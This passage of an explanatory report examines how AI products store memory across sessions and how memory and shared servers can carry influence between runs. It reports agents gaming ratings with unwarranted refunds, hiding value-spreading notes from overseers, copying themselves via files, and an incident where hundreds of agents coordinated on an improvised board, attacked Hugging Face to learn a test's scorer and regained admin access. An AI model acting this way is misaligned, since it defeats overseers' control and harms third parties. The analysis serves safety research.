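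The last mechanism is *background consolidation*, in which a process outside any chat rereads old material and rewrites the memory. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming". In its example, the entry "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The same process could record that the user now lives in Glasgow, even if she hadn't opened ChatGPT since March. Such a change happens outside her turns and sessions, so an episode boundary drawn around her chats excludes it.

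### What each product keeps

Most products combine several of these mechanisms. The first table lists what they store, and the second shows how widely that information applies and how users can control it.

| Feature | Launched | What it keeps | Who writes it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories | April 2024 | A list of facts | The model, on request or unprompted | When likely to improve a reply |
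| ChatGPT dreaming | April 2025; new version June 2026 | Memories drawn from past chats, with a readable summary | A background process | When likely to improve a reply |
| Claude chat search | August 2025 | The old chats themselves | Nobody; the software searches them | When the user asks |
| Claude memory | September 2025; new version August 2026 | Short files, one per topic | The model, during the chat | From the next chat onwards |
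| Gemini saved info | Before August 2025 | Facts and preferences | The user, or the model on request | In later chats |
| Gemini past chats | August 2025 | Details from earlier chats | Automatic | When relevant to a later chat |
| Claude Code's CLAUDE.md | With the product, in 2025 | Instructions and project facts | The user | At the start of each session |
| Claude Code's auto memory | February 2026 | An index and separate notes | The model, during the session | The index at the start, other notes as needed |
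| OpenClaw memory | With the product, in November 2025 | Daily logs and a file of lasting facts | The model | At the start of a session, or by search |

| Feature | Does it cross projects or users? | Default | How to inspect, edit or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | Crosses chats; a project-only setting confines it | Apparently on for personal accounts | Correct the summary, delete saved entries, or switch memory off |
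| Claude chat search | Covers either all chats outside projects or the chats in one project | On for paid plans | Switch it off in settings |
| Claude memory | Crosses chats; each project has its own memory | On for personal plans, off for Team and Enterprise | Read, edit or delete each topic; pause or reset everything |
| Gemini memory | Crosses chats | On for past chats | Switch it off in settings; delete old chats |
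| CLAUDE.md | Reaches the whole team through the shared repository | Loads if the file exists | Edit the file |
| Auto memory | Crosses sessions in one repository on one machine | On in local sessions | Browse or switch it off with the `/memory` command; edit the files |
| OpenClaw memory | Crosses sessions in one agent's folder | On | Edit the files |

OpenAI opened ChatGPT's saved memories to free users in September 2024. In April 2025, it let ChatGPT draw on all past chats for paying users, and in June it gave free users a lighter version with short-term continuity. OpenAI implied that the 2025 version was on by default by saying it wouldn't apply to people who had already opted out of memory.

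iClarified's *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT* (2026) dates the latest version to 4 June 2026. It went first to paying users in the United States. OpenAI had cut the computation that dreaming needs for free users by a factor of about five, which made it affordable to offer them the full system too. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The memory can even shape the web searches that ChatGPT runs, for instance by adding the user's location.

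Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* introduced Claude's memory feature, first for Team and Enterprise customers, with a separate memory for each project so that confidential discussions wouldn't mix with other work. The August 2026 version replaced the daily summary for most users. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now adds to its topic files during a chat, so if the user mentions a new deadline, the next chat can take it into account. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, reads and writes the same memory when it runs in the cloud, so a fact from a casual chat can affect a budget the agent draws up months later.

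By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive information to memory, such as details about health, religion or politics. Users can choose to let it save these, but Anthropic never allows it to save some information, including criminal history and financial account numbers.

Google made Gemini's memory of past chats automatic in August 2025 (9to5Google, 2025). The setting is on by default, and was first available with one model in selected countries (Google, *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*). Free users outside Europe got it in February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026), and Google later extended it to the UK, again on by default (Google, *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*). Users can also type in facts for Gemini to remember, or ask it to save something during a chat (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*).

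Users can now also move memories between companies' assistants. Google's *Make the switch* gives users a prompt to paste into a rival assistant, which then summarises the information it has about them. Gemini saves the summary for use in later chats. Anthropic offers a similar import, which it calls experimental.

Claude Code's auto memory holds four kinds of notes: about the user, corrections the user has made, the state of the project, and where to find outside information. When Sawers (2026) described the feature in March, its notes also covered debugging insights and architecture decisions. Anthropic now has Claude leave out whatever it can work out from the code. The notes stay on one machine, and a subagent doesn't see the main agent's notes unless it is a copy that inherits the whole conversation. A CLAUDE.md file can be shared more widely, since colleagues who download the repository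 get it too, and a company can install one for everyone who uses a machine.

Other developers can build the same kind of memory into their own products. With a tool from Anthropic, Claude checks a folder of notes before starting a task and can create, change or delete files there.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, runs on the user's own computer and keeps its memory there as plain text, so the user can read everything it has saved in a text editor. If it uses a commercial model, it still sends the relevant notes to that model's provider for processing.

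### Deleting and switching off

An assistant's memory can outlast the conversation that would explain it. OpenAI warns that a saved memory remains after the user deletes the chat it came from, so the user has to delete both. Claude's older memory system removed deleted chats from its summary, but in the new one, entries stay until the user deletes them individually. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps its notes.

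If a user pauses Claude's memory, Claude never adds chats from that period to it, even after the user resumes memory. But ChatGPT may use chats from a period when memory was off if they are still in the user's history when the user turns memory back on. OpenAI reserves the right to use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, whatever the memory settings.

All three assistants offer a kind of chat that leaves no memory behind. Claude's version is called incognito, and Anthropic says it neither uses nor adds to memory. ChatGPT's *temporary chats* originally worked the same way, but the user can now choose at the start whether such a chat reads existing memories. If it does, earlier chats affect the temporary chat, but it doesn't affect later ones unless the user saves it, which turns it into a regular chat that ChatGPT may draw on.

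### Stored text and changed weights

The memory features above can all work without changing the model's weights. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues distinguish *in-context learning*, where a model adapts to information in its input, from *in-weight learning*, where training changes the model itself. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026), they find that current memory systems for large models rely almost entirely on in-context learning and leave the core model frozen.

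A large part of the reason is that training on new material can overwrite older abilities, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. It is also often unclear what a model should learn from a real conversation, because nobody has scored the result. Adding a line of text to a file avoids both problems, and the user can delete the line later.

Dorovatas and colleagues point out that memories stored as text either keep growing or need compression that may discard something important. Claude Code has the compression problem on a small scale. It loads its memory index at the start of a session only up to a set size, so if the index grows past that size, the software prompts the model to shorten it. Dorovatas and colleagues propose a system that saves experiences as they happen and occasionally trains the core model on what those experiences have in common.

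ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Claude Code and OpenClaw all meet the basic definition of continual learning, because they save text during use and read it in later sessions. But they are fairly weak learners. Most of what they save is about one person or one project, and it reaches other users only if someone shares it. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps track of time, but these tests don't measure whether it gets better at a type of work with practice. Claude Code's notes on corrections are closer to that kind of learning, since they could stop the agent from repeating a mistake.

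Cursor is the clearest known case of a product whose model weights change with use. It retrains its Composer model on data from live use, as often as every five hours. Everyone who uses Composer then gets the updated model, whereas a saved memory normally affects only the person it describes. Researchers have also experimented with training OpenClaw agents on feedback users gave during ordinary work, but this training isn't part of the product's memory.

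ChatGPT's weights can also change with use, but more slowly. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user opts out. This training changes a future model rather than the one the user is talking to. Whether ChatGPT counts as a continual learner in its weights therefore depends on whether "ChatGPT" means a single model or the product across successive models.

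### What the companies don't disclose

Users can't see everything that ChatGPT remembers about them. OpenAI says that the memory summary may leave out details, and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Anthropic promises that Claude's settings page lists everything Claude remembers, so that page should be more complete. Neither company says how long after a chat any training on it happens, or how remembered information enters that training.

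They also don't explain how they train the models that write the memories. OpenAI describes an evaluation that rewards the model for using remembered facts correctly in a reply, which measures how well the model reads its memory. OpenAI doesn't say whether the process that writes the memory is ever rewarded for how later chats turn out, as MemAgent's updates were for the final answer. If so, the incentivized episode for that process extends beyond the chat in which the user mentioned the fact, possibly by months.

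## What does saved memory pass from one session to the next?

A memory store carries information between sessions: text that a model writes in one session becomes part of its input in another. Training may or may not reward the model for using the store this way, depending on how the developer trains whichever model does the writing. Researchers have published several training methods, with rewards that cover anything from a single edit to 32 sessions.

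### How an assistant counts two dogs

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, give an example from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations for testing memory. In one session, Andrew mentions that he has adopted a dog named Buddy. In a later session he says he has adopted another, named Scout. Afterwards, the system has to answer how many dogs he has. The news about Scout travels from his message to the answer in five steps:

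1. *Extraction.* A model reads the conversation and picks out facts worth keeping, such as the adoption of Scout.
2. *Writing.* A memory manager, also a language model, looks at similar entries and decides whether to add an entry, update one, delete one or change nothing.
3. *Storage.* The entry stays in the memory as text.
4. *Retrieval.* When the question arrives, the software searches for the 60 entries that most resemble it.
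5. *Answer.* An answer agent, another language model, selects the relevant entries and replies "2 dogs".

An untrained manager failed at the second step. It treated the news about Scout as contradicting the entries about Buddy and deleted those entries, so no later session could have counted two dogs. A trained manager merged both adoptions into one entry.

The reward arrives at the fifth step, when the software checks the answer. Credit can go to the answer, the edit and the extraction, which models write, but not to storage or search, which are ordinary software here. The model learns to use whatever is in its memory if only the answer gets credit, but if the edit also gets credit, it learns to write things that will be useful later. How much later depends on the number of sessions between the edit and the question.

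### Three ways to treat the writer

Many systems use an ordinary model as the memory manager and give it instructions instead of training it for the job. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes one such manager, which used GPT-4.1-mini with the instructions from Memory-R1. Over 1,400 sessions with 40 personas, it made 65,411 decisions and left the memory unchanged in 89 per cent of them. The other 7,013 decisions changed the memory available to later sessions, but nothing that happened in those sessions changed the manager.

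Memory-R1 trains the manager on one edit at a time. For each turn of a conversation, another model first builds a temporary memory from the preceding turns. The manager then makes its edit, and an answer agent, whose weights are frozen during this training, answers a question linked to that turn. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. The question stands in for a later session, but no other session comes between it and the edit, so the reward doesn't reflect what happens to the entry after further edits. The paper's appendix also outlines a loop over several turns, which could assign credit to earlier edits. However, *MMLA* (2026), which compares such systems, describes the reward as coming from the answer that follows the proposed edit.

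Training the memory manager and the answer agent on 152 questions gave an F1 score of 45.0 on LoCoMo, compared with 30.4 for the best untrained system. Some of that gain comes from the answer agent reading memory better rather than the manager writing it better.

*Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent's memory edits for their usefulness after later sessions. The agent reads a series of conversations and other texts and edits its memory after each. A fixed search tool and a frozen model then answer questions from the final memory. Every edit, including the first, gets the same reward for those answers. Training raised the average score of a four-billion-parameter model from 0.389 to 0.642.

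The reward in Mem-α also scores each edit immediately. One part checks whether the command ran, and another uses a separate model to judge whether the new entry is valid for its type of memory. When Wang and colleagues removed the validity check, the average fell to 0.543. Rewarding the final result evidently gave the model too little guidance on individual entries, much as one score for a long conversation gives little information about any single reply.

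Training can also change how much a model writes for later use. In *AtomMem* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning on question answering at first mostly read its memory and did little to maintain it. As training went on, it read far less and created, updated and deleted far more entries.

How good a saved entry looks can depend on when the developer checks the memory. Suppose the manager can save Andrew's news as a detailed entry or a short one. The detailed entry gives better answers straight after the session, but in later sessions the manager often mistakes it for outdated information and deletes it.

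| When the developer scores the edit | Detailed entry | Short entry | Which entry training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | Neither |
| Straight after the session | 0.9 | 0.8 | Detailed |
| After 30 more sessions | 0.5 | 0.8 | Short |

The incentivized episode extends past the session only in the last row. In that case, training rewards the model for writing entries that survive later edits as well as for writing accurate ones. Clear wording would help an entry survive, but a false warning against ever deleting it might also help.

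### Credit across 32 sessions

Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, extend credit over up to 32 sessions. One model both extracts facts and edits the memory. Call the memory after session $t$ $M_t$, the memory after the last session $M_T$, and the questions whose evidence comes from session $t$ $Q_t$. Leaving aside a detail about memory size, the method uses two rewards for edits in session $t$:

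$$r_t^{\text{local}} = R(M_t, Q_t) \qquad\qquad r_t^{\text{global}} = R(M_T, Q_t)$$

$R$ is the F1 score of a frozen answer agent that uses that memory, minus a penalty if the memory grows too large. Both rewards use the same questions, but the local reward is computed with the memory at the end of the session and the global reward with the memory at the end of the whole series.

The local reward is meant to make comparisons fair. GRPO compares several attempts at one task and assumes that they all faced the same situation. With memory, that stops being true after the first session. An attempt may do badly in session 10 because of an edit it made in session 2. The software therefore picks some sessions at random, restores the memory as it stood just before each one and reruns that session several times. The reruns start from identical memories, so differences in their scores come from the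 edits in that session and ordinary randomness in the answers. Adding these reruns raised F1 on LoCoMo from 46.6 to 49.7.

Training with credit assigned over so many sessions is difficult. When the researchers trained on 32 sessions from the start, F1 on the validation questions peaked at 0.47 and then collapsed to 0.27. The share of needed evidence missing from the memory rose from under 10 per cent to over 70 per cent, because early mistakes carried over into every later session. Training on 8 sessions, then 16, then 32 avoided the collapse. The instability is therefore an obstacle to long incentivized episodes, but developers can get around it by lengthening the episodes in stages.

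The global reward credits edits in session 3 if facts from that session are still usable after session 32. It doesn't credit them for making session 10 go better, unless a question needs evidence from both sessions. If the model deletes a session 3 fact during session 10, the deletion mostly lowers the reward for session 3 rather than the reward for session 10. This could teach a model to write entries that it is less likely to delete in later sessions. The paper reports no such entries, but its experiments weren't designed to look for them.

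The conversations are also fixed in advance, so Andrew says the same things in session 20 whatever the model saved in session 3. Memory-R2 can therefore reward a model for preserving facts about him, but not for using those facts to change what he does. In a live product, memory affects the assistant's replies, which in turn affect what the user says and does. Using the same reward there would reward the model for influencing people over many sessions.

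### Old records, new behaviour

Memory can change an agent's behaviour even if nobody trains the agent to use it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of work on real software bugs. After each round, the agent summarised strategies from its attempts. The researchers then put these strategies into its context and asked it to write harmful code. The agent's weights stayed the same throughout, but its refusal rate fell from 99.4 per cent without the strategies to 54.4 per cent with them, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

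This is a large effect, but its cause isn't clear, because the researchers only compared an agent that had the strategies with one that had no memory. To find out whether the strategies themselves caused the harm, they would also need to test the agent with an equally long, unrelated text.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues tested records of past dealings with people, using 40 cases they wrote in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. In one medical case, reassurance had earned good feedback before, and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to a user who had been shot by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing. Across seven models, an average of 71.8 per cent of responses put past success ahead of the interests of the user or others affected, compared with none without the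 histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the result shows how models respond to a misleading record, not how often such records arise.

In a third experiment, the record built up as a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated requests. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

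This experiment involved no weight updates, so it has no incentivized episode in Carlsmith's sense. But storing the rating beside the action acted partly like a reward, because it made the agent more likely to repeat the action. The rating came at the end of the interaction, before anyone could count what the refund had cost the firm. Storing quick ratings in memory can therefore lead an agent to behave short-sightedly for many sessions. The evidence for a sudden collapse is weak, since it comes from ten test requests at a time in one scenario.

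Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, and the average rate of unsafe responses in the 40 cases fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. An outsider could also exploit this weakness by planting false memories.

These experiments used records of tasks, so they don't show whether a stored profile of a user makes an assistant more flattering. The evidence that an assistant's own notes make its apparent values drift is even weaker. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) mentions reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. Some people suspected that its memory feature played a part. Herd says he hasn't studied these reports closely or tried to reproduce them.

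### The same goals with new beliefs

Herd's own argument is that a new belief can change what an agent does even if its goals stay the same, because the agent acts on its goals through its beliefs. Most of what an agent learns, such as which folder reports belong in, only makes it better at its job. But an agent whose goal is to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that some AI systems count as people. Once it saves that conclusion, it may apply the same goal to those systems in every later session. Herd calls this a change in the agent's *effective* or *functional* alignment.

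Developers can't easily prevent this by blocking one kind of memory, because nothing clearly separates beliefs that change how an agent applies its goals from beliefs that make it more useful. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) adds that agents will sometimes have practical reasons to think about their goals. For example, an agent may find that being helpful conflicts with being honest and decide which comes first. Without memory, that decision would be lost when the chat ends, but an agent that saves it can turn it into a standing rule for itself and any other instances that share its memory.

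The argument shows that such changes are possible, but not how often they would happen or whether they would be bad. Herd thinks reflection might make an agent's values more stable and coherent, which could help or harm alignment. He suggests giving current models a memory and watching how their beliefs develop in simulated text worlds. When he wrote, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. Coding agents now keep their own notes on each project, so researchers could also study how their beliefs develop in ordinary use.

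### Which values get written down

Alex Mallen describes a more specific danger in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025). *Memetic* spread means an idea or value passes from one instance to another by copying. Mallen imagines an AI that sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it responds in a small, immediate way, such as replacing meaningless filler text with something more pleasant. Occasionally, it writes a note that people can't read, encouraging later instances to improve the welfare of AIs. Over many such notes, the concern might grow strong enough to motivate taking power over the company.

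His general argument is that instances differ in what they value, and those that want long-term influence have a reason to pass their values on to later instances. Their values are therefore especially likely to end up in shared memory, and many such values are dangerous. Myopic instances have no such reason, so even if nearly all instances are myopic, the few that aren't may write most of the notes about what to value.

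A rare value could spread through saved notes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20 later sessions read each note and that one in ten of them writes a similar note. Each note then leads to two more on average, so the value spreads even if only one session in 10,000 writes such a note without having read one. If the developer audited 1,000 sessions before release, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that none of them contained such a note. If only five sessions read each note, each note leads to half a note on average, and the value dies out. Memory that covers only one user or one project limits the spread because fewer sessions read each note.

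Larger audits might not solve the problem. Mallen points out that a developer can fill an artificial memory with as much text as a deployed one would hold, but can't easily reproduce months in which each note influenced the next and only some notes survived. He calls the risk "currently speculative" and says there are no clear examples of it. In the nearest cases, people carry the behavior between chats. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Adele Lopez's account of chatbot personas that persuaded users to recreate them in new chats and share the prompts that produce them.

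### Is selection on notes weaker than training?

A critic of the argument replies that selection among text memories will probably be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning. If selection produced scheming more readily than short-sighted reward seeking, the critic argues, training would probably have produced it already. A model that finishes training without scheming goals is therefore unlikely to acquire them from its notes, especially since its weights still push it towards its usual character. The critic expects sloppy work and tricks for getting high scores to spread instead.

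The critic also argues that selection weakens as the horizon lengthens, because selecting notes by their results after six months allows only two rounds a year, while selecting them daily allows hundreds. Notes that spread quickly should therefore crowd out notes that serve a long-term plan.

The reply in the same discussion is that dangerous goals could arise without selection among notes, either from an unusually ambitious task or from an agent's reflection on its values. Deployment also gives an agent more reason to think ahead, because its work usually remains and later instances continue it, unlike in training. An agent that cares about a project therefore has a reason to protect its influence over those instances. On this view, a clean training record does lower the risk, but not below the risk of scheming that arises before release. The critic grants that long-term thinking comes more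 naturally in deployment, but still doubts that plain-text notes would lead to scheming.

The critic's argument is stronger for current systems. A channel between sessions only gives an agent the means to influence its successors, and what spreads through it depends on what gets notes kept and followed. The refund experiment fits the critic's prediction, since the habit that took hold was a quick way to earn a rating and had nothing to do with seeking power. But the critic's comparison assumes that selection among notes is separate from reinforcement learning, and methods like Memory-R2 combine them. If developers train models to write entries that last through many sessions, reinforcement learning will favour lasting entries. Developers could at least test for this tendency before release, because it would come from the trained model rather than from a memory that builds up later.

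### Reading and deleting the notes

Memory in plain text has a safety advantage over changes to the weights because people can inspect it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks are much greater when changes are unlimited and hard to interpret. With text, a developer can read what an agent has concluded, check whether the same idea appears in many instances, and remove the memories if the agent drifts too far from the version that passed its tests. The essay expresses cautious optimism that pre-release tests will remain good enough for agents whose memory is text and whose changes stay within limits.

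Mallen warns that a model might easily hide a message in readable, ordinary-looking notes, and that memory people can read may turn out to be less useful to the agent than memory they can't read. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent whose personality and experience are all in files could reproduce itself by passing those files to another copy of the model, without stealing any weights.

Reading a saved memory may not reveal how it will affect an agent's behavior, even when the memory is accurate. The service agent's record of a refund followed by a high rating was true, and someone checking the memory might well have left it there. Running the same request with and without the memory is a better test of its effect. Shao and colleagues used this comparison to show that the unsafe responses in their 40 cases depended on the histories. The method is harder to apply to an agent in the middle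 of a project, because a copy without the memory may lack facts it needs for the work, and many differences between the two responses will then be harmless.

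## What happens when separate runs share files, servers or websites?

Deleting an agent's notes doesn't end its influence on later runs, because the agent also changes things outside its memory. Suppose the firm had deleted the coding agent's note about the payment tests on Monday night, but the agent had also written "fails at random" in a comment beside those tests or closed a support ticket with the same words. Tuesday's session could still have read the claim and skipped the tests. One run might also affect another through a database, a public web page or a *cache*, which stores files so that software doesn't have to fetch or build them again.

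### What a reset restores

After a true reset, nothing that earlier runs did affects what the next run can observe. If $s_0$ is everything the next run could read at its start, including servers and websites outside its own machine, then

$$P(s_0 \mid \text{actions in earlier runs}) = P(s_0)$$

The world can differ from one run to the next, as long as earlier runs didn't cause the difference. For example, a news site may carry new stories. The model's weights are an exception, because training is meant to change them.

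Developers usually run each agent in a *container*, an isolated workspace that software builds from a stored set of files. Resetting the container rebuilds it from that set, which covers only part of what a run may have changed:

| What the run left behind | After an ordinary container reset |
|---|---|
| Files inside the container | Replaced by the stored versions |
| Programs running in the container | Stopped or restarted |
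| Folders shared with other machines | Unchanged |
| Caches, databases and repositories on other servers | Unchanged |
| Tickets, emails and public web pages | Unchanged |
| Passwords or access keys copied elsewhere | Still there, and usable until someone revokes them |

A reset can erase an agent's memory of a message without deleting the message. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe containers at OpenAI that sometimes reset in the middle of a run. The agent's memory went back to an earlier point, but anything it had posted to a shared server stayed there. Some agents apparently began backing up their notes on that server so that the notes would survive a reset.

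### A helper file in a shared cache

Suppose two runs, one after the other, need the same program, which is slow to build. The first run can save a working copy in a shared cache, with instructions. Doing so takes time and lowers its own chance of success from 60 to 55 per cent. A later run that finds the file succeeds 80 per cent of the time instead of 60. Whether training rewards the first run for saving the file depends on how the developer compares results. The numbers are invented:

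| What the developer compares | Save the file | Don't save it | Favoured choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first run's own success | 0.55 | 0.60 | Don't save |
| The first run's success minus the average of both runs | −0.125 | 0 | Don't save |
| The two runs' successes added together | 1.35 | 1.20 | Save |
| Two versions of the model, each with its own cache | 0.75 | 0.60 | Save |
| Two versions of the model sharing one cache | 0.75 | 0.80 | Don't save |

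If one run helps another through a shared file, server or website, scoring each run alone gives the first run no credit for the help. If both runs are attempts at the same task and the software subtracts their average score from each, as GRPO does, helping also lowers the first run's adjusted score, because the second run's success raises the average. With a shared reward, the first run benefits from helping.

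The last two rows show an outer loop, in which the developer compares two versions of a model over many runs and keeps the one that scores better. The first version always saves the file and the second never does. With separate caches, runs of the first version usually start with a file from an earlier run, so they gain 20 points from it and lose 5 by saving another. With a shared cache, runs of the second version use the first version's files without losing the 5 points, so the developer keeps the version that never saves the file. Context swapping relied on a similar transfer of benefits to rivals, but it assumed that the copies of the environment were otherwise separate.

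Using the file raises the later run's own score under all these schemes, and it clearly raises the number being compared under all of them except the subtraction of a shared average. Myopic training can therefore teach a model to search shared places for useful material, and to ask other agents for help if an answer is likely to arrive before the run ends. It gives the model no similar incentive to leave help for strangers. But the same weights control searching, asking and answering, so a model that learns to search and ask may start answering as well.

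### Search queries that become web pages

An agent can leave information for later runs without intending to communicate. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a post by Anthropic, describes online shops that automatically create a lasting public page from each search query, even if no product matches it. An agent looking for an obscure blog post may type a long description into such a shop's search box. The description then becomes part of a web address, where a later agent working on the same question may find it. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* compares this to the scent trails ants leave for one another, but doesn't settle whether agents could use the pages to coordinate.

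Leaks of this kind matter for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, because an agent may come across someone else's work on a question. A correction to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* reports that an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent version of the test. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, and the overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. This suggests that the leaks this check caught had little effect on the score, but the correction covers unintended solutions in general, so it doesn't measure the effect of the shop pages.

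### The message board at OpenAI

A much larger case became public in July 2026. OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, but many containers fetched software packages from the same internal service. Agents first left a file there on 20 April, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 8 May, an agent in a training run left another by accident while trying to get around a task it couldn't complete. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing file left a note for others: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May, other agents had found such notes and begun to write their own.

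Heavy use by agents brought the service down on 4 July. Two days later, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and on 8 July an agent stuck on one of them posted a request for help on the new service.

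Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

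Agents that couldn't succeed alone were the most likely to seek each other out. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

OpenAI had isolated the containers from one another but not the services they shared. A service meant only for installing software connected hundreds of runs. After a few agents discovered that it could carry messages, the others only had to come across those messages. A developer who wants runs to be independent therefore has to check everything that two runs can both reach. If agents have shared their findings, their scores are also no longer separate measurements of what a model can do by itself.

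### Why the board came back

OpenAI erased the messages on 6 July, which removed the old board as a channel, but agents built a new one within two days. While the old board existed, OpenAI had trained the agents that later started the new one, so the weights may have carried the habit across the reset.

OpenAI's review of earlier training runs found rare cases of agents collaborating through improvised channels. Agents first wrote notes to shared services, often as external memory or to test how something worked. Other agents that found the notes sometimes concluded that they weren't alone and could use the service to collaborate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI believes it grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents helps.

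In one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. This fits the helper-file example, in which a run benefits from what it finds even if training never rewards the run that left it. But OpenAI's account doesn't separate credit for using a message from credit for writing one. The account is also based on reading the agents' recorded reasoning afterwards, and Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

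### Helping peers and investing in later runs

There is strong evidence that agents in the July evaluation coordinated deliberately. They addressed each other by name, divided up work and argued about who was allowed to change shared files. About ten hours after the main board began, an agent introduced itself that had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. Wijk and colleagues traced assignments to this second agent in 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs.

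An agent that cared only about its own score could have done much of this. The group was looking for a general way to fool the scorer, which would have helped every member whose task was impossible. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, and 21 showed interest in helping their peers or the group. An AI system assigned these labels, and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely.

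Other actions are harder to explain this way. Some agents set up scripts to send information about the scoring process to the board after they submitted their work and their runs ended. One wrote in its reasoning that this didn't help it but that it would do it anyway for the shared pool. But the agent that proposed the idea deleted its own script minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

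Several agents that did take such risks thought they had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for having seen an answer they hadn't properly earned. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." OpenAI's scorer didn't make this check, so the agents may have given up real chances of success. Their choices show some willingness to help other runs even when it could hurt their own chances, but not how much they would have risked if they had expected to pass.

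Almost all the help went to agents running at the same time in the same evaluation. There is much weaker evidence that agents gave anything up so that runs that hadn't yet started would do better. Later runs did benefit from what earlier ones had left. After 13 July, a new wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first wave's method of signing messages. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents based on a different internal model found code and key material from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the package service.

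These cases show that influence can pass between runs, and even between models, through a server that nobody has emptied. They don't show that the earlier agents left the material for that purpose. A developer could test this by giving an agent a task and a shared cache. In some runs, the developer would tell the agent that later runs will use the cache, and in the rest, that the cache will be emptied. If the agent accepted a lower score in order to leave useful files, and did so only when it expected later runs to find them, that would be direct evidence of investment.

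## What happens when a model is trained on its own deployment?

The messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another survived on a server. A model can also affect its successors through their weights, if the developer trains the next version on what the current one did with users. This training runs in a loop:

1. The model replies to users or does work for them.
2. The users respond, for instance by keeping an edit, pressing a thumbs-down button or asking again.
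3. The developer turns these responses into rewards, or picks out good replies for the model to imitate.
4. Training produces a new version, which the developer releases to users.

Reinforcement learning in practice usually mixes live and stored data, so a survey, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), separates learning during a deployment from learning between deployments. Each interaction can have its own reward, but its effects persist afterwards. Users keep their habits, programmers keep the code, and the next version of the model retains what was learned. Because the model's influence crosses every episode boundary, whether training rewards it for shaping next week's users depends on how long after an action its effects still count towards the reward.

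Ordinary user messages can supply the rewards. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5 per cent of user messages, people tried the same request again with some feedback, while only 1.25 per cent expressed praise. In one method, a model rewrites its reply in response to the feedback and is then trained to prefer the rewrite. In another, a reward model ranks candidate replies using a description of the user drawn from past chats. Both methods improved an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but the users' messages came from a fixed dataset, so the trained model's replies could not change what users asked next. In a live version of the second method, the model's earlier replies could help shape the user preferences that the reward model uses to rank later ones.

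### Cycles of months and cycles of hours

| System | Time between versions | User response that training uses |
|---|---|---|
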